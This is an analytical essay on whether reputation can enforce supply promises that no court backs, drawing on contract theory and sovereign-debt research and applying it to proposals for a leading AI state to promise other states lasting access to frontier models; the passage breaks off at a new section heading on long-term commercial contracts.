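# Reputation as a guarantee of supply promises, and why it weakens when the stakes are high

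## What could make a powerful supplier keep a promise that no court can enforce?

A supply promise is a supplier's commitment to keep delivering a good, a service or access to a technology. The recipient has paid, invested or given something up because it expects delivery. When both are companies in one country, a court can usually enforce the promise. When the supplier is a state, or a company that takes orders from one, there is often no court that could compel it to deliver. Recipients then often have to rely on the supplier's reputation, which is what others believe, from its past conduct, about whether it will keep its promises. Economists have studied how reputation supports promises in trade, employment and foreign lending. The question now also arises in AI policy, where several proposals would have countries without leading AI systems rely on promises from countries that have them.

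### An offer of lasting access to AI

Suppose a state whose companies build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier systems, promises other states permanent, low-priced access to its best systems for their ministries, hospitals, laboratories and firms. In return, the states that accept agree to stop building frontier systems of their own and to apply the leading state's safety rules at home.

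The offer combines several ideas, most of which have already been published. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club of states led by the United States and its allies, loosely modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and computing power from states that refuse to join. Sharing the benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation and nonproliferation. It could take the form of subsidised access to models, computing capacity set aside for running them, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash. The combined offer asks for more than O'Keefe does, because he would let members keep building frontier systems under common rules. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, came closer to the offer by recommending that the US government support access to useful AI applications abroad,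 partly to reduce other countries' demand for their own frontier computing capacity.

Access to finished AI systems is a better thing to promise than money or machines. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Clare, Manning and Dennis separate three things that a leading state could share: the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and the financial proceeds. Resources would help recipients build their own AI, which defeats the purpose here. Proceeds are flexible but give recipients no part in the technology. Access is relatively tractable, in their view, as long as someone guards against misuse. They also list what a leading state could hope to gain: market share against China, support for its own approach to governing AI, acceptance of common safety standards as a condition of access, and a less reckless race, because the losers would be less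 badly off. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, likewise treats shared AI technology as an inducement for states behind the frontier to sign.

Clare and colleagues concede two objections to the whole idea. Markets may spread AI widely without any agreement, and governments may be reluctant to share models they regard as strategic assets. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. The likely takers are therefore states that had little prospect of reaching the front anyway. Some of them already face a milder version of the choice. In *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on a leaked letter in which the State Department warned 35 partner countries that they cannot belong to both American and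 Chinese AI initiatives.

The trouble with the offer is that the recipient must act first. It cancels its training programme and planned data centres, and its engineers find work elsewhere. The supplier provides access later, one year at a time. After five or ten years, the supplier has had much of what it wanted and the recipient could rebuild only slowly, so a breach may look attractive. A breach here means withholding, cutting or worsening the promised supply without a reason that the parties had accepted in advance. Providing last year's model, slowing the service or tripling the price could each be a breach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a nuclear precedent for partners who contribute early and are later excluded: after the Second World War, the United States shut Britain and Canada out of decisions about the atomic bomb and denied them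 access to it.

O'Keefe worries about the opposite case, in which a recipient takes computing hardware or a copy of a model and then ignores the rules. The supplier could guard against this by keeping the models on its own computers and giving recipients remote access, but it could then also end that access within hours. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain permission before any foreign national used two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company disabled both. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported the end of the restrictions at the close of that month. The episode concerned a domestic safety dispute and does not show a broken promise to any foreign government, but it does show how quickly access can end. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda,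 lists as an open question what recourse there would be if a party with unilateral control of AI development broke an agreement.

### Courts, collateral, retaliation and reputation

A court can order a supplier to deliver or pay damages, but collecting the money can be expensive. In *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, a review of the economics of contracts, MacLeod (2006) explains that a buyer will probably not sue over a $100 defect, because collecting would cost more than that, but may well sue over a $10,000 one. If the supplier is a government that ignores the judgment, the buyer in effect cannot collect, however large the claim.

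Collateral is something of value that the supplier hands over beforehand and forfeits if it breaches, such as money held by a neutral third party. Retaliation is harm that the recipient or its friends inflict on the supplier beyond ending their dealings with it, such as tariffs, asset seizures or sabotage. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns controls built into AI chips, describes a scheme that would make retaliation easy. Each bloc of states could disable much of the other blocs' AI computing power through a kind of operating licence. The paper also describes a technical guarantee, under which a state would load a model onto other states' controlled chips in a way it could not reverse. Those states would not have to rely on the supplier's reputation for that model, because the supplier could no longer withhold it.

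When only reputation backs a promise, the only consequence of breaking it is that others deal with the supplier differently or stop dealing with it. This can happen in two separate ways.

Reputation can work as a penalty because a supplier that breaks its promise loses future business. This doesn't require buyers to learn anything about the supplier's character. In the market MacLeod describes, buyers may already know that a seller cares only about profit. They pay a good price as long as the goods are good. After a bad delivery, they expect all later deliveries to be bad and stop buying. The seller expects no more sales and so has no reason to maintain quality. These two expectations support each other, and the prospect of losing buyers this way keeps the seller honest.

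Reputation can also work by showing recipients what kind of supplier they face. They start out unsure whether the supplier is an upright type that keeps its agreements even when breaking them would be profitable. MacLeod discusses a 1982 result of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson about a repeated game that both players know will end. If both are known to be selfish, neither cooperates in the last round, because nothing follows it. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. A small chance that the other player is upright changes this. A selfish player then imitates an upright one, because a single breach would reveal its type, and defects only when few rounds remain. People in laboratory experiments behave much like this, cooperating early and defecting towards the end.

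The difference between reputation as information and reputation as a penalty matters when a government changes. Foreigners learn rather little about a new administration's scruples from the old one's conduct, so reputation is weak as information for a while. But the new administration has the same future dealings to lose, so the penalty may deter it just as it did the old one. A clean record from ordinary years may also be a poor guide to conduct when far more is at stake.

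### The condition for keeping the promise

To model the penalty alone, let v be the yearly value to the supplier of honest dealing, in money, influence or security, beyond what it would have without the relationship. Let G be the gain from breach, which is what the supplier gets at once by breaking the promise instead of keeping it. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains when the benefit is a year away. If d = 0.9, a benefit of 10 is worth 9 today if it arrives in one year and 8.1 if it arrives in two.

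Suppose that after a breach nobody ever deals with the supplier again. If it keeps its promise, it gets v this year and v in every later year. If it breaches, it gets v + G this year and nothing afterwards. This year's v appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves G on one side and the later years on the other:

F = d·v + d²·v + d³·v + …

F is the future value of the relationship, the discounted worth of the later dealings that a breach would cost the supplier. Multiplying the series by d gives the same series without its first term. Hence F − d·F = d·v, and

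F = d·v / (1 − d).

The supplier keeps its promise if

G ≤ d·v / (1 − d).

With v = 10 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 9 / 0.1, or 90. A supplier that earns 10 a year from honest dealing will therefore keep its promise unless it would gain more than 90 by breaking it. (The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.) The limit depends heavily on the supplier's patience: it would be 40 with d = 0.8 and 190 with d = 0.95. MacLeod arrives at the same condition for a seller who has promised to compensate buyers for defective goods. The seller pays as long as the compensation is no larger than the discount factor times the value of the relationship from the next period on.

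G, the supplier's gain from breaking its promise, varies from year to year. Diverting computing power from a foreign partner might bring the supplier 5 in a normal year, 60 in a severe shortage and 300 in a war scare. The normal year and the shortage fall within the self-enforcing range, where the supplier gains more by keeping the promise than by breaking it. The war scare falls outside that range. A breach is most likely when the stake is existential, meaning the supplier believes that keeping the promise endangers its survival, or final, meaning it expects that nobody will be able to punish it afterward. A supplier might expect to escape punishment if it had a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could prevail over all rivals indefinitely.

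The variable v measures the supplier's benefit. The damage a breach would do to the recipient, however great, does not enter the condition. Also, v must be above zero. MacLeod traces this point to Klein and Leffler, who argued in 1981 that buyers can discipline a seller by taking their custom away only if the price exceeds the seller's cost. Under perfect competition the seller earns no surplus, so the limit on G is zero and reputation cannot support the promise.

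Under the AI offer, subsidised access may well lose money, so v would have to come from what recipients keep doing for the supplier: following its safety rules, enforcing its export controls and declining Chinese systems. A concession that the recipient can never take back adds nothing to v. For example, letting its own AI programme decay beyond repair may be a state's largest sacrifice but do the least to protect it, because the supplier keeps that advantage whether or not it honours its side.

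### Changing one assumption at a time

The limit of 90 rests on generous assumptions. Each row of the table alters one of them and leaves the others alone.

| What changes | Calculation | Largest gain from breach at which the promise still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 | 90 |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that the relationship ends anyway | 0.81 × 10 / 0.19 | about 43 |
| Punishment lasts only three years | 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 | about 24 |
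| A breach puts only half of the dealings at risk | 0.9 × 5 / 0.1 | 45 |
| After a breach the supplier has a substitute worth 6 a year | 0.9 × (10 − 6) / 0.1 | 36 |

If a relationship has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has only about a 35% chance of lasting ten more years. The supplier gets next year's benefit only if the relationship survives until then, so its effective discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An election, a rival technology or a recipient that runs out of money could end the relationship. Each of these risks leaves the supplier with less to lose by breaching today, because it might have lost the future dealings anyway.

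Short punishments deter a supplier even less. Nearly three quarters of the original 90 comes from dealings more than three years away, and the supplier keeps all of that if recipients return in the fourth year.

A supplier that breaks a promise puts more of its business at risk if other partners react as well as the injured one. If only the injured recipient stops dealing with it, a supplier with thirty partners loses little. MacLeod cites historical work on communities that solved this problem. The Maghribi traders of the Middle Ages kept track of one another's business, so a merchant who cheated one member could expect the others to punish him. Private law merchants also kept records of traders' reputations. Theorists have since shown that such arrangements can work even if not everyone witnesses a breach, provided that some information about it reaches the cheat's later partners.

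A good fallback also weakens the promise, because a breach costs the supplier only the difference between v and whatever it can earn afterwards. Better courts can therefore destroy an informal agreement that worked well without them, a point MacLeod credits to Schmidt and Schnitzer. Once contracts cost little to enforce, two parties who fall out can go on trading under a formal contract, so the threat of breaking off deters less. An AI supplier's fallback might be selling the same scarce computing capacity to other customers. It might also be selling to the injured recipients again, because nobody else sells anything comparable. A supplier without close rivals is therefore harder to punish than an ordinary one.

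Combined, the yearly risk that the dealings end, a three-year punishment and exposure of only half the dealings lower the limit from 90 to about 10, the value of one year's honest dealing.

### Hidden breaches and honest failures

All of this assumes that recipients notice a breach. If there is only an even chance that they will, the expected penalty halves and the limit drops to 45. A breach that stays hidden for years is more tempting still. Suppose the supplier can skimp for three years before anyone finds out, gaining G each year. In present value, it gains 2.71 × G and loses only the dealings from the fourth year on, which are worth 72.9, so it has reason to keep its promise only if G is no more than about 27. Remote access to AI lends itself to this sort of breach because a recipient can tell at once that a service has been cut off, but cannot easily tell whether its version is as good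 as the one the supplier uses at home.

There is some evidence that publicity alone can make reputation affect how businesses behave. MacLeod describes a study by Jin and Leslie of restaurants in Los Angeles County, where a new rule required restaurants to display their health inspection grades near the entrance. The inspections did not change, but diners began to choose by the grades, restaurants took more care over hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell significantly. Diners can easily go to another restaurant, however, an option most states would not have with a frontier AI supplier.

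The opposite mistake is to punish a supplier that did its best. MacLeod gives the example of a lorry-load of fruit that arrives on time but spoiled because the cooling unit broke down in transit. If recipients treat every such accident as a breach, honest suppliers will lose relationships through bad luck. A supplier that expects this has less reason to protect the relationship, and the calculation is the same as in the table's row for a 10% chance of ending. A workable promise must therefore allow for excusable interruptions, which are failures to deliver that recipients accept as justified and do not punish.

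But if a supplier can be excused for breaking a promise for good reasons, it can also invent such reasons. Ely and Välimäki, whose model MacLeod summarises, imagine an honest mechanic who cannot build a good reputation, because a dishonest one can recommend an expensive, unnecessary repair and return a car that runs just as well. Security reasons raise the same difficulty for AI. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, the US administration asked two leading AI companies not to give new models to Britain's AI testing institute before American authorities had reviewed them. It had reversed the request by mid-October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain would have found it hard to tell whether the request was a sincere security check or a first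 step towards keeping the best models in the US.

The parties can reduce the problem by agreeing beforehand on what counts as a breach. In one of MacLeod's versions, the seller keeps its reputation after delivering defective goods and loses it only if it refuses to remedy the defect. Observers then have a simpler fact to check.

### The temptation to forgive

Even a breach that everyone sees may go unpunished, because breaking off relations will not undo the supplier's gain. If dealing with each other was worthwhile before the breach, it probably still is, and both sides would do better to resume. A supplier that foresees this has little reason to fear punishment. MacLeod writes that self-enforcing contracts are "not renegotiation proof", meaning that the parties would want to bargain their way out of the punishment when the time came to carry it out. In earlier work with Bergin, he found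 a basic conflict between requiring an agreement to be self-enforcing and requiring it to be efficient whatever happens.

Economists have a partial answer, which MacLeod and Malcomson adapted from Pearce. A threat to punish is credible if the party that has to carry it out loses nothing by doing so. In a sale, this means the buyer should be roughly indifferent between buying from this seller and having no seller at all. The buyer then loses nothing by leaving a seller who cheats. If that seller later offers a lower price, the buyer takes it as a sign that the seller means to cheat again.

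The AI offer would put most recipients in the opposite position. A state that kept a modest programme of its own, or a second supplier, could bear the losses from leaving. A state whose hospitals and tax offices run on the supplier's models would gain from returning to the supplier on almost any terms, and the supplier can predict this. Clare and colleagues list such dependence as a drawback of benefit sharing for states that want technological independence, but note that a leading state with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage.

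## Why do states repay foreign debts when they could refuse?

A government that has borrowed abroad is like the supplier in a supply promise, because it has already had its benefit and must now deliver. The lender is the recipient, refusing to repay is the breach, and the gain from breach is the money the government keeps. Sovereign debt, meaning the debt of governments, is easier to study than gas or AI because both sides exchange money, everyone can see whether a payment arrived, and the records go back centuries.

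Courts give lenders little help, as *Poor-Country Borrowing in Private Financial Markets and the Repudiation Issue* (Eaton and Gersovitz, 1981) explains. The borrower's own courts may refuse to hear the case. Courts in the lender's country often respect the immunity of foreign states, and a lender that wins must still find something to seize. Governments rarely sent soldiers to collect debts even before 1929, and by the 1930s the United States had rejected the practice. During the Depression, most governments of poor countries defaulted. At the end of 1935, $1,173 million of the $1,523 million in Latin American dollar loans held by Americans (77%) was in default on interest. Private lenders nevertheless returned, and by 1978, 96 developing countries had about $161 billion in long-term loans from them, including sums not yet paid out.

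### Exclusion from credit as the penalty

Eaton and Gersovitz argued that states repay because they will need to borrow again. For example, a country whose harvest sometimes fails might borrow in bad years and repay in good ones. If it refuses to repay in a good year, it can consume more that year, but lenders will turn it away when the next harvest fails.

The benefit of defaulting grows with the size of the debt, while the harm depends on how badly the country will need credit later. Lenders who understand the country's position will not let it borrow beyond the point where the two are equal, which is its debt ceiling. As with any supply promise, the condition is G ≤ F, where the gain from breach (G) is the debt and the future value of the relationship (F) is the value of later credit. A country whose income swings widely loses more from being shut out of credit, so it can safely borrow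 more, at least if the swings are predictable. If they are not, a run of bad years may make default attractive just when a payment falls due, so the swings could raise or lower the ceiling.

*Reviving Reputation Models of International Debt* (Cole and Kehoe, 1997) uses a simple economy, illustrated here with invented numbers. A country can plant a crop every second year. Planting costs 100, and the harvest a year later is worth 150 but cannot be stored. The country has no money of its own, so it borrows 100 at 10% interest, which is also the rate at which it discounts the future. After the harvest it repays 110, consumes the remaining 40, and then borrows again.

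Suppose that after a default the country could neither borrow nor save, and so could never plant again. It would gain 110 by refusing to pay, but lose 40 every second year from then on. Discounted at 10%, those losses are worth about 190, so the country repays.

The threat does not work on a borrower that does not expect to need credit again. Eaton and Gersovitz point out that a country planning to borrow for a few years and then stop will pay nothing once its repayments exceed its new loans, and that lenders who expect this will not lend to it. Fast-growing countries pose a milder form of this problem, because they want money now and expect to be rich later. An AI supplier that needs its partners' restraint only until it has secured its lead would resemble these borrowers.

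Lenders cannot deter default just by charging defaulters more interest, because a government that refused to repay the first loan can also refuse to pay the higher rate on the second. Recipients would make the same mistake if they responded to a broken supply promise by demanding a more generous one, since the supplier could break that one too.

### The defaulter with a savings account

In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argued against this explanation by assuming that a defaulter can deposit the money it didn't repay in a foreign bank. Eaton and Gersovitz had assumed that the country would have poor means of saving for later bad years.

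In the planting example, the country needs 100 in year 2. At 10% interest it can have that by depositing 90.9 in year 1.

| | Country repays | Country defaults in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1: harvest | 150 | 150 |
| Year 1: payment to lenders | 110 | 0 |
| Year 1: deposit abroad | 0 | 90.9 |
| Year 1: consumption | 40 | 59.1 |
| Year 2: money for planting | new loan of 100 | savings of 100 |
| Year 3: consumption | 40 | 59.1 |

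The defaulter is better off in year 1 and in every harvest year after that. Its extra 19.1 every second year has a present value of exactly 110, the debt it refused to pay. It keeps the whole gain from breach and loses nothing by being excluded from credit, because its own savings now replace the loans.

Lenders might try to prevent this by offering larger or more flexible loans later on. The general argument shows why that does not help:

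1. A country's debt cannot exceed the value of everything it will ever earn. Its debt, discounted to the present, must therefore reach a peak at some point.
2. At the peak the country stops paying. Whenever it would have made a payment, it deposits the same amount abroad, and whenever it would have borrowed, it withdraws that amount.
3. The account never runs dry. Its balance equals the peak debt with interest, minus whatever the country would have owed by then, and the peak is by definition the larger of the two.
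4. The country can therefore consume and invest exactly as an honest borrower would, and still have money over.
5. Lenders foresee the default and refuse to lend up to the peak. Whatever lower limit they choose becomes the new peak, and the same reasoning applies to it, until no lending is left.

For example, suppose the interest rate is 10% and a country's debt peaks at 110 in year 1. Under its agreement, it pays 50 that year, borrows another 30 in year 2 and repays the remaining 105.6 in year 3. If it defaults instead, it deposits the 50, which grows to 55 by year 2. It then withdraws the 30 it would have borrowed, and the remaining 25 grows to 27.5 by year 3. Until then it has had as much to spend as if it had kept to the agreement, but it now has 27.5 in the bank and does not have to pay the 105.6.

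A savings account does not protect a country against a sudden disaster as well as a flexible lender might. Bulow and Rogoff therefore assume that the defaulter can also buy insurance. The country pays the premium in advance, so the insurer does not need to trust it.

Under certain assumptions, Bulow and Rogoff prove that a reputation for repayment cannot support any debt. They assume that the country is small and faces many competing lenders, so it does not need any one of them. They also assume that foreign banks and insurers keep their promises to the country because their own courts make them, and that creditors cannot seize its deposits. Finally, they assume that the country can find investments or insurance that pay out roughly when it would have wanted to borrow, and that lenders can see what it does.

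Their second theorem allows creditors to harm a defaulter directly. Lending is then possible up to the discounted value of the harm, and a good reputation adds nothing to that limit. *A Constant Recontracting Model of Sovereign Debt* (1989) describes how creditors go to courts in their own countries, threaten to seize the defaulter's shipments and deprive it of the short-term credit that most trade needs. Peruvian officials put the cost of getting round such measures at 10 to 15% of the value of trade. If a country exports 40 a year and default would cost it a tenth of that, it would lose 4 a year. At 10% interest that loss is worth 40 today, so the threat could support a debt of at most 40. The real limit may be lower, because creditors would usually settle for part of their money before carrying out the threat.

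### Where a defaulter can keep its money

Eaton and Gersovitz had considered saving and thought it a poor option for a defaulter. Creditors might confiscate its assets abroad, so it might have to save in gold, which pays no interest, or invest in projects at home such as irrigation dams.

In the planting example, however, gold would be enough. The country could put 100 of its 150 into gold, consume the other 50 and plant again the next year. That 50 is more than the 40 it gets by repaying. It would have to lose over 9% of its savings every year, through theft, seizure or storage costs, before borrowing and repaying became better. So the country's choice depends mainly on whether its savings are safe, and much less on whether they earn a good return.

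A state's assets abroad are not always safe. In 1979 banks set Iranian deposits against Iran's debts, and the freezing of Russian reserves in 2022 showed that even a large power can lose the use of its money abroad. Bulow and Rogoff accept that creditors can seize a defaulter's foreign assets, and give this as the reason why countries do not default and save. But they class seizure as a legal sanction. The creditor is enforcing a claim, which does not depend on whether anyone trusts the debtor.

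When a creditor holds a legal claim, the debtor can offer to repay part of the debt if the creditor drops the rest. But a debtor cannot negotiate its reputation with every future lender. Bulow and Rogoff concluded that a country gains by negotiating a reduction in its debt, and that lenders will not hold the reduction against it.

They also conceded that lenders may not be interchangeable. If switching lenders costs a country something, reputation can support a debt up to that cost. They thought the cost was small for most borrowers, since one bank's money is as good as another's. Partners in a supply promise may be much harder to replace.

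### A reputation that reaches beyond lending

Cole and Kehoe accept that a single lending relationship cannot sustain debt if a defaulter can save, but they object that governments have other relationships that depend on trust. They call a reputation partial if conduct in one field affects trust only in that field, and general if it affects trust in other fields too. If reputation is general, a government that cheats its bankers also loses the confidence of oil companies, domestic investors or military allies.

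In the planting example, the government might also earn 20 a year from an oil company that keeps operating as long as it trusts the government. If defaulting on the bank loan also drove the company away, the government would lose that income from the following year on, a loss worth 200 at 10% interest. This exceeds the 110 it would still gain by defaulting, so it repays. Oil income of less than 11 a year would not be enough to prevent default.

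The other relationship must stay valuable. A second group of bankers would not help, because defaulting on both would double the gain as well as the loss. Jointly building a single space station would not help either. Once it is nearly finished, a government has little left to lose by cheating. Bankers know this and will not lend near the end, which removes the reason to repay earlier loans, and so on back to the start. Cole and Kehoe distinguish between transient and enduring benefits. For a promise of lasting AI access, cooperation on one project would be a transient benefit, while trade or a defence pact could be an enduring one.

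In the simplest version of the model, an oil company need not care whether the government has defaulted on its bankers. The company can consistently expect the government either to keep honouring oil contracts after a default or to break them. If it expects them to be honoured, a default does not harm the oil relationship, and no debt can be sustained. Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, removed this ambiguity by adding a small chance that the government is upright, the same device that sustains cooperation in the repeated game of Kreps and his co-authors. An upright government keeps every kind of contract, so an ordinary government that breaks one reveals to everybody that it is not upright. It therefore keeps all its contracts or breaks them all. Under this assumption, a sufficiently valuable second relationship supports as much debt as a court would.

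How much a default damages a government's reputation as a treaty partner depends largely on whether honesty is a single trait. A government may be scrupulous with its allies and ruthless with foreign banks. If its partners know this, they can infer little from a default about whether it will keep its next treaty.

Cole and Kehoe use Peru as an example. When President Alan García took office in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies, one of which he later nationalised. Capital flight accelerated, and in 1987 he moved to nationalise the banks and insurers. Cole and Kehoe take this as a sign that investors had judged him correctly from his first actions. But García broke debt and oil contracts at the same time, so the case cannot show that a default on debt alone would have frightened other investors.

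Bulow and Rogoff had briefly considered something similar, a default that sets off a trade war. They replied that the damage from the trade war would then set the limit on debt, and that a reputation for repaying loans would still contribute nothing. Both sides agree that a lending relationship alone cannot enforce repayment if the borrower can save, and that losses elsewhere can make the borrower repay. They disagree about whether the withdrawal of outsiders counts as a sanction or as lost reputation. This difference matters in practice to recipients of a supply promise, because a sanction requires somebody to act to hurt the supplier, whereas a general reputation works as soon as outsiders become more careful for their own sake.

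### Defaults that lenders excuse

None of the models so far allows a country to miss a payment and keep its good reputation. Grossman and Van Huyck (1985), in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim*, started from three historical patterns: defaults happen in identifiably bad times, they are usually partial, and the country can often borrow again soon afterwards. They concluded that lenders distinguish an excusable default, which both sides had implicitly provided for, from repudiation, a refusal to pay what was due in the circumstances.

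The loan in their model also serves as insurance. Suppose a country has an income of 200 in four years out of five and 150 in the fifth, and lenders want an average return of 10% on a loan of 100. Both sides understand that the country will pay 120 in a good year and 70 in a bad one. The payments average the required 110, and the country keeps 80 in either case. Formally, it defaults on 50 in the bad year, but the higher payments in good years compensate the lenders, so they have no reason to punish it. If the country pays only 70 in a good year, that counts as repudiation, and in the model it never gets another loan. A rational government will not repudiate as long as the debt stays under a ceiling, which is lower if the government is impatient, is not very averse to risk, or has poor investment opportunities.

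A supplier could similarly promise full service in ordinary years and a stated part of it in a shortage. Recipients who had agreed to this would treat the reduced service as an excusable interruption.

Excusing missed payments in bad years works only if lenders can tell a bad year from a good one. Grossman and Van Huyck assume that lenders can verify the country's luck. Atkeson (1987), in *International Lending with Moral Hazard and Risk of Repudiation*, studied lenders who cannot see whether a government invested their money or consumed it. He found that the best available contract must then include recurrent debt crises, presumably because a borrower that suffered nothing after poor results would have little reason to invest.

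The distinction makes reputation more workable, but it does not answer Bulow and Rogoff's objection. A country that can buy the same insurance for cash does not need a lender, whether understanding or strict. Grossman and Van Huyck avoid this problem by assuming that savings can only partly smooth consumption.

### What happened to countries that defaulted

Early evidence suggested that lenders forgive defaults quickly. Bulow and Rogoff cite two 1987 studies, one by Eichengreen and one by Lindert and Morton, in which a country's repayment record had little bearing on its later ability to borrow, and its national income and volume of trade mattered more. Later studies mostly supported this, finding that defaulters paid little extra interest and were often borrowing again within two years.

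Tomz came to a different view in a 2007 book on three centuries of lending to governments. He concludes that concern for reputation is what sustains lending and repayment. In his theory, investors have no record by which to judge a first-time borrower. They revise their view as it becomes an established debtor, and revise it most when it acts against their expectations. They therefore learn a good deal when a government keeps paying through a depression, but hardly anything when it pays during a boom.

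Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that earlier researchers had missed the penalty because they recorded only whether a country had defaulted, when the punishment might depend on how much creditors lost. They collected the terms of all 180 restructurings with foreign banks and bondholders between 1970 and 2010, in 68 countries. In a restructuring, the borrower exchanges old debt for new debt on easier terms. For each one, they compared the present value of the new claims with that of the old, discounting both at the interest rate the country faced just after the exchange. The average loss was 37%, as when creditors give up claims worth 100 and receive claims worth 63. Half of the losses were between 23% and 53%.

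They then measured borrowing costs after restructurings, using monthly data from 47 countries on bond spreads, the extra interest a government pays over a safe borrower. They allowed for lasting differences between countries and for conditions in each year. When creditors' losses were 22 percentage points larger, spreads were 1.5 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and still 0.7 points higher in the fourth and fifth. The country was also 50% less likely to return to international capital markets in any given year.

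These penalties are real but not obviously large enough to deter a default. On a debt of 100, imposing an extra loss of 22 points on lenders saves the government 22. If it then paid 1.5 points more for five years on a new debt of the same size, the extra interest would come to 7.5. To deter the default, exclusion from the market would have to cost the government more than the remaining 14.5, and that cost depends on the country's alternatives to borrowing, as Bulow and Rogoff said. The results are also correlations. A government that imposes heavy losses is often in deep trouble, and lenders may be charging for the trouble as well as for the losses.

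The damage at home may be greater than the extra interest. Trebesch and Zabel separated hard defaults from soft ones by how governments paid and negotiated, and by how much private foreign creditors lost. Hard defaults were associated with a much steeper fall in output, of up to ten percent. They tried to account for the possibility that a slump causes a confrontation with creditors rather than the reverse, but this is hard to rule out completely. Even if the default did cause the fall, lost trade credit, frightened investors and trouble in domestic banks could each have contributed.

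*Sovereign Bonds Since Waterloo*, by Meyer, Reinhart and Trebesch, covers more than 300 debt restructurings since 1815. Full repudiation was rare, and in the median case creditors lost less than half of what they were owed. Investors in foreign government bonds still earned average returns high enough to compensate them for such losses. This roughly fits Grossman and Van Huyck's account, in which lenders price in a partial default in hard times. Much of the historical record therefore concerns governments that paid as much as they felt they could, and it is weaker evidence about governments that could easily pay but prefer not to. A supplier that breaks a supply promise will often be in that second position, able to deliver but unwilling.

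### Telling reputation from sanctions

Wright's *New Empirical Results on Default* lists the penalties that economists have proposed as reasons why states repay: lost access to credit, lost reputation outside the credit market, disruption of trade, and lawsuits, especially since a 1976 US law on the immunity of foreign states. One default can trigger all of them, so if the country then borrows less, any of these penalties could explain the drop.

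Two findings fit reputation better than sanctions as the reason states repay. Cruces and Trebesch measured borrowing costs after the restructuring, when the creditors who took part had exchanged their old claims for new ones. Threats to sue over the old claims can hardly explain why new lenders still charged more five years later. Either the lenders remembered, or the country's economy was still weaker in ways the data did not capture. The pattern Tomz describes also points to reputation. A newcomer has as much to fear from foreign courts as an established borrower of the same size, so sanctions alone give investors no reason to treat the two differently.

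Other facts suggest that lenders do not rely on reputation alone. Bulow and Rogoff observe that lenders who did would not mind contracts governed by the debtor country's law, whereas a theory of legal sanctions predicts that lenders will insist on the courts of major creditor countries. Bulow and Rogoff also note that defaulters have typically had to settle with their old creditors before new ones would lend, which looks more like the enforcement of a claim than a general loss of trust.

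The frequency of sanctions is poor evidence of whether the threat of them makes states repay. Cole and Kehoe, relying on English's historical work, found little sign of creditors imposing sanctions in the twentieth century, and so doubted that sanctions explain repayment. But Bulow and Rogoff would expect few sanctions even if the threat worked perfectly, because debtors and creditors both prefer to settle.

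During the American Civil War, the Confederacy was still paying interest on its foreign cotton bonds in March 1865, amid hyperinflation and only weeks before its capital fell. A government so close to defeat had little future borrowing to protect, so a more immediate motive, such as access to trade, is more likely. *Gunboats, Reputation, and Sovereign Repayment*, which examines the episode, finds that trade sanctions can promote repayment but can account for only a small amount of lending. Any lending beyond that would have depended on reputation or some other sanction.

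Investors sometimes relied on the reputation of the bank that sold a government's bonds, rather than on the government's own. According to *Bonds and Brands*, those who knew little about foreign governments paid more for bonds that a famous bank had agreed to sell. Such a bank had its own reputation with investors to protect.

In *At Least Four Theories for Sovereign Default*, Eberhardt compared four explanations using data on developing and emerging economies from 1970 to 2015. Reputation and international spillovers, meaning effects between countries, had the largest influence on whether a country defaulted. The evidence for punishment and domestic politics was less convincing. This is the most direct comparison of the four, and it favours reputation. But a country's history of default reflects its lasting economic problems as well as what lenders think of it, and a statistical test cannot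 easily separate the two.

There is fairly good evidence that lenders remember defaults, but weaker evidence that this alone makes governments repay, because governments usually also faced the possibility of sanctions and the measured rise in borrowing costs after a default is modest.

### What the supplier has left after a breach

In Bulow and Rogoff's argument, the foreign bank account is such a good fallback that a country loses nothing by defaulting. An AI supplier's fallback would be the chips, data centres, revenue and experience it accumulates while its partners hold back from building their own systems. It would keep all of these after a breach. The danger is greatest at the equivalent of the debt's peak, when recipients have given up the most and the supplier still has the most to deliver.

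The comparison gives recipients some hope. A defaulting country gets by because money from one source is as good as money from another. Some of what an AI supplier wants from its partners is harder to replace, such as enforcement of its export controls, adherence to its safety rules or the use of military bases. If only the recipients can provide these things, the supplier would lose them by breaking its promise, and reputation can support the promise up to the value of that loss, even in Bulow and Rogoff's model. If the recipients are easy to replace, or the supplier no longer needs them, the promise depends on other partners also pulling back when it is broken. Cole and Kehoe's condition then applies: for as long as the promise is meant to last, those other relationships must be worth more to the supplier than what it would save by withholding access.

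## What keeps suppliers to long-term contracts, and when do they break them?

Commercial contracts are a closer match for a supply promise than sovereign debt is. Governments usually default when they are short of money, whereas a company that has promised gas or coffee for years ahead can be tempted to break its contract even when it is able to deliver, because the market price has risen and another buyer would pay more. Researchers can also use market prices to measure how much a supplier could have gained by doing so.

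### A price worth protecting

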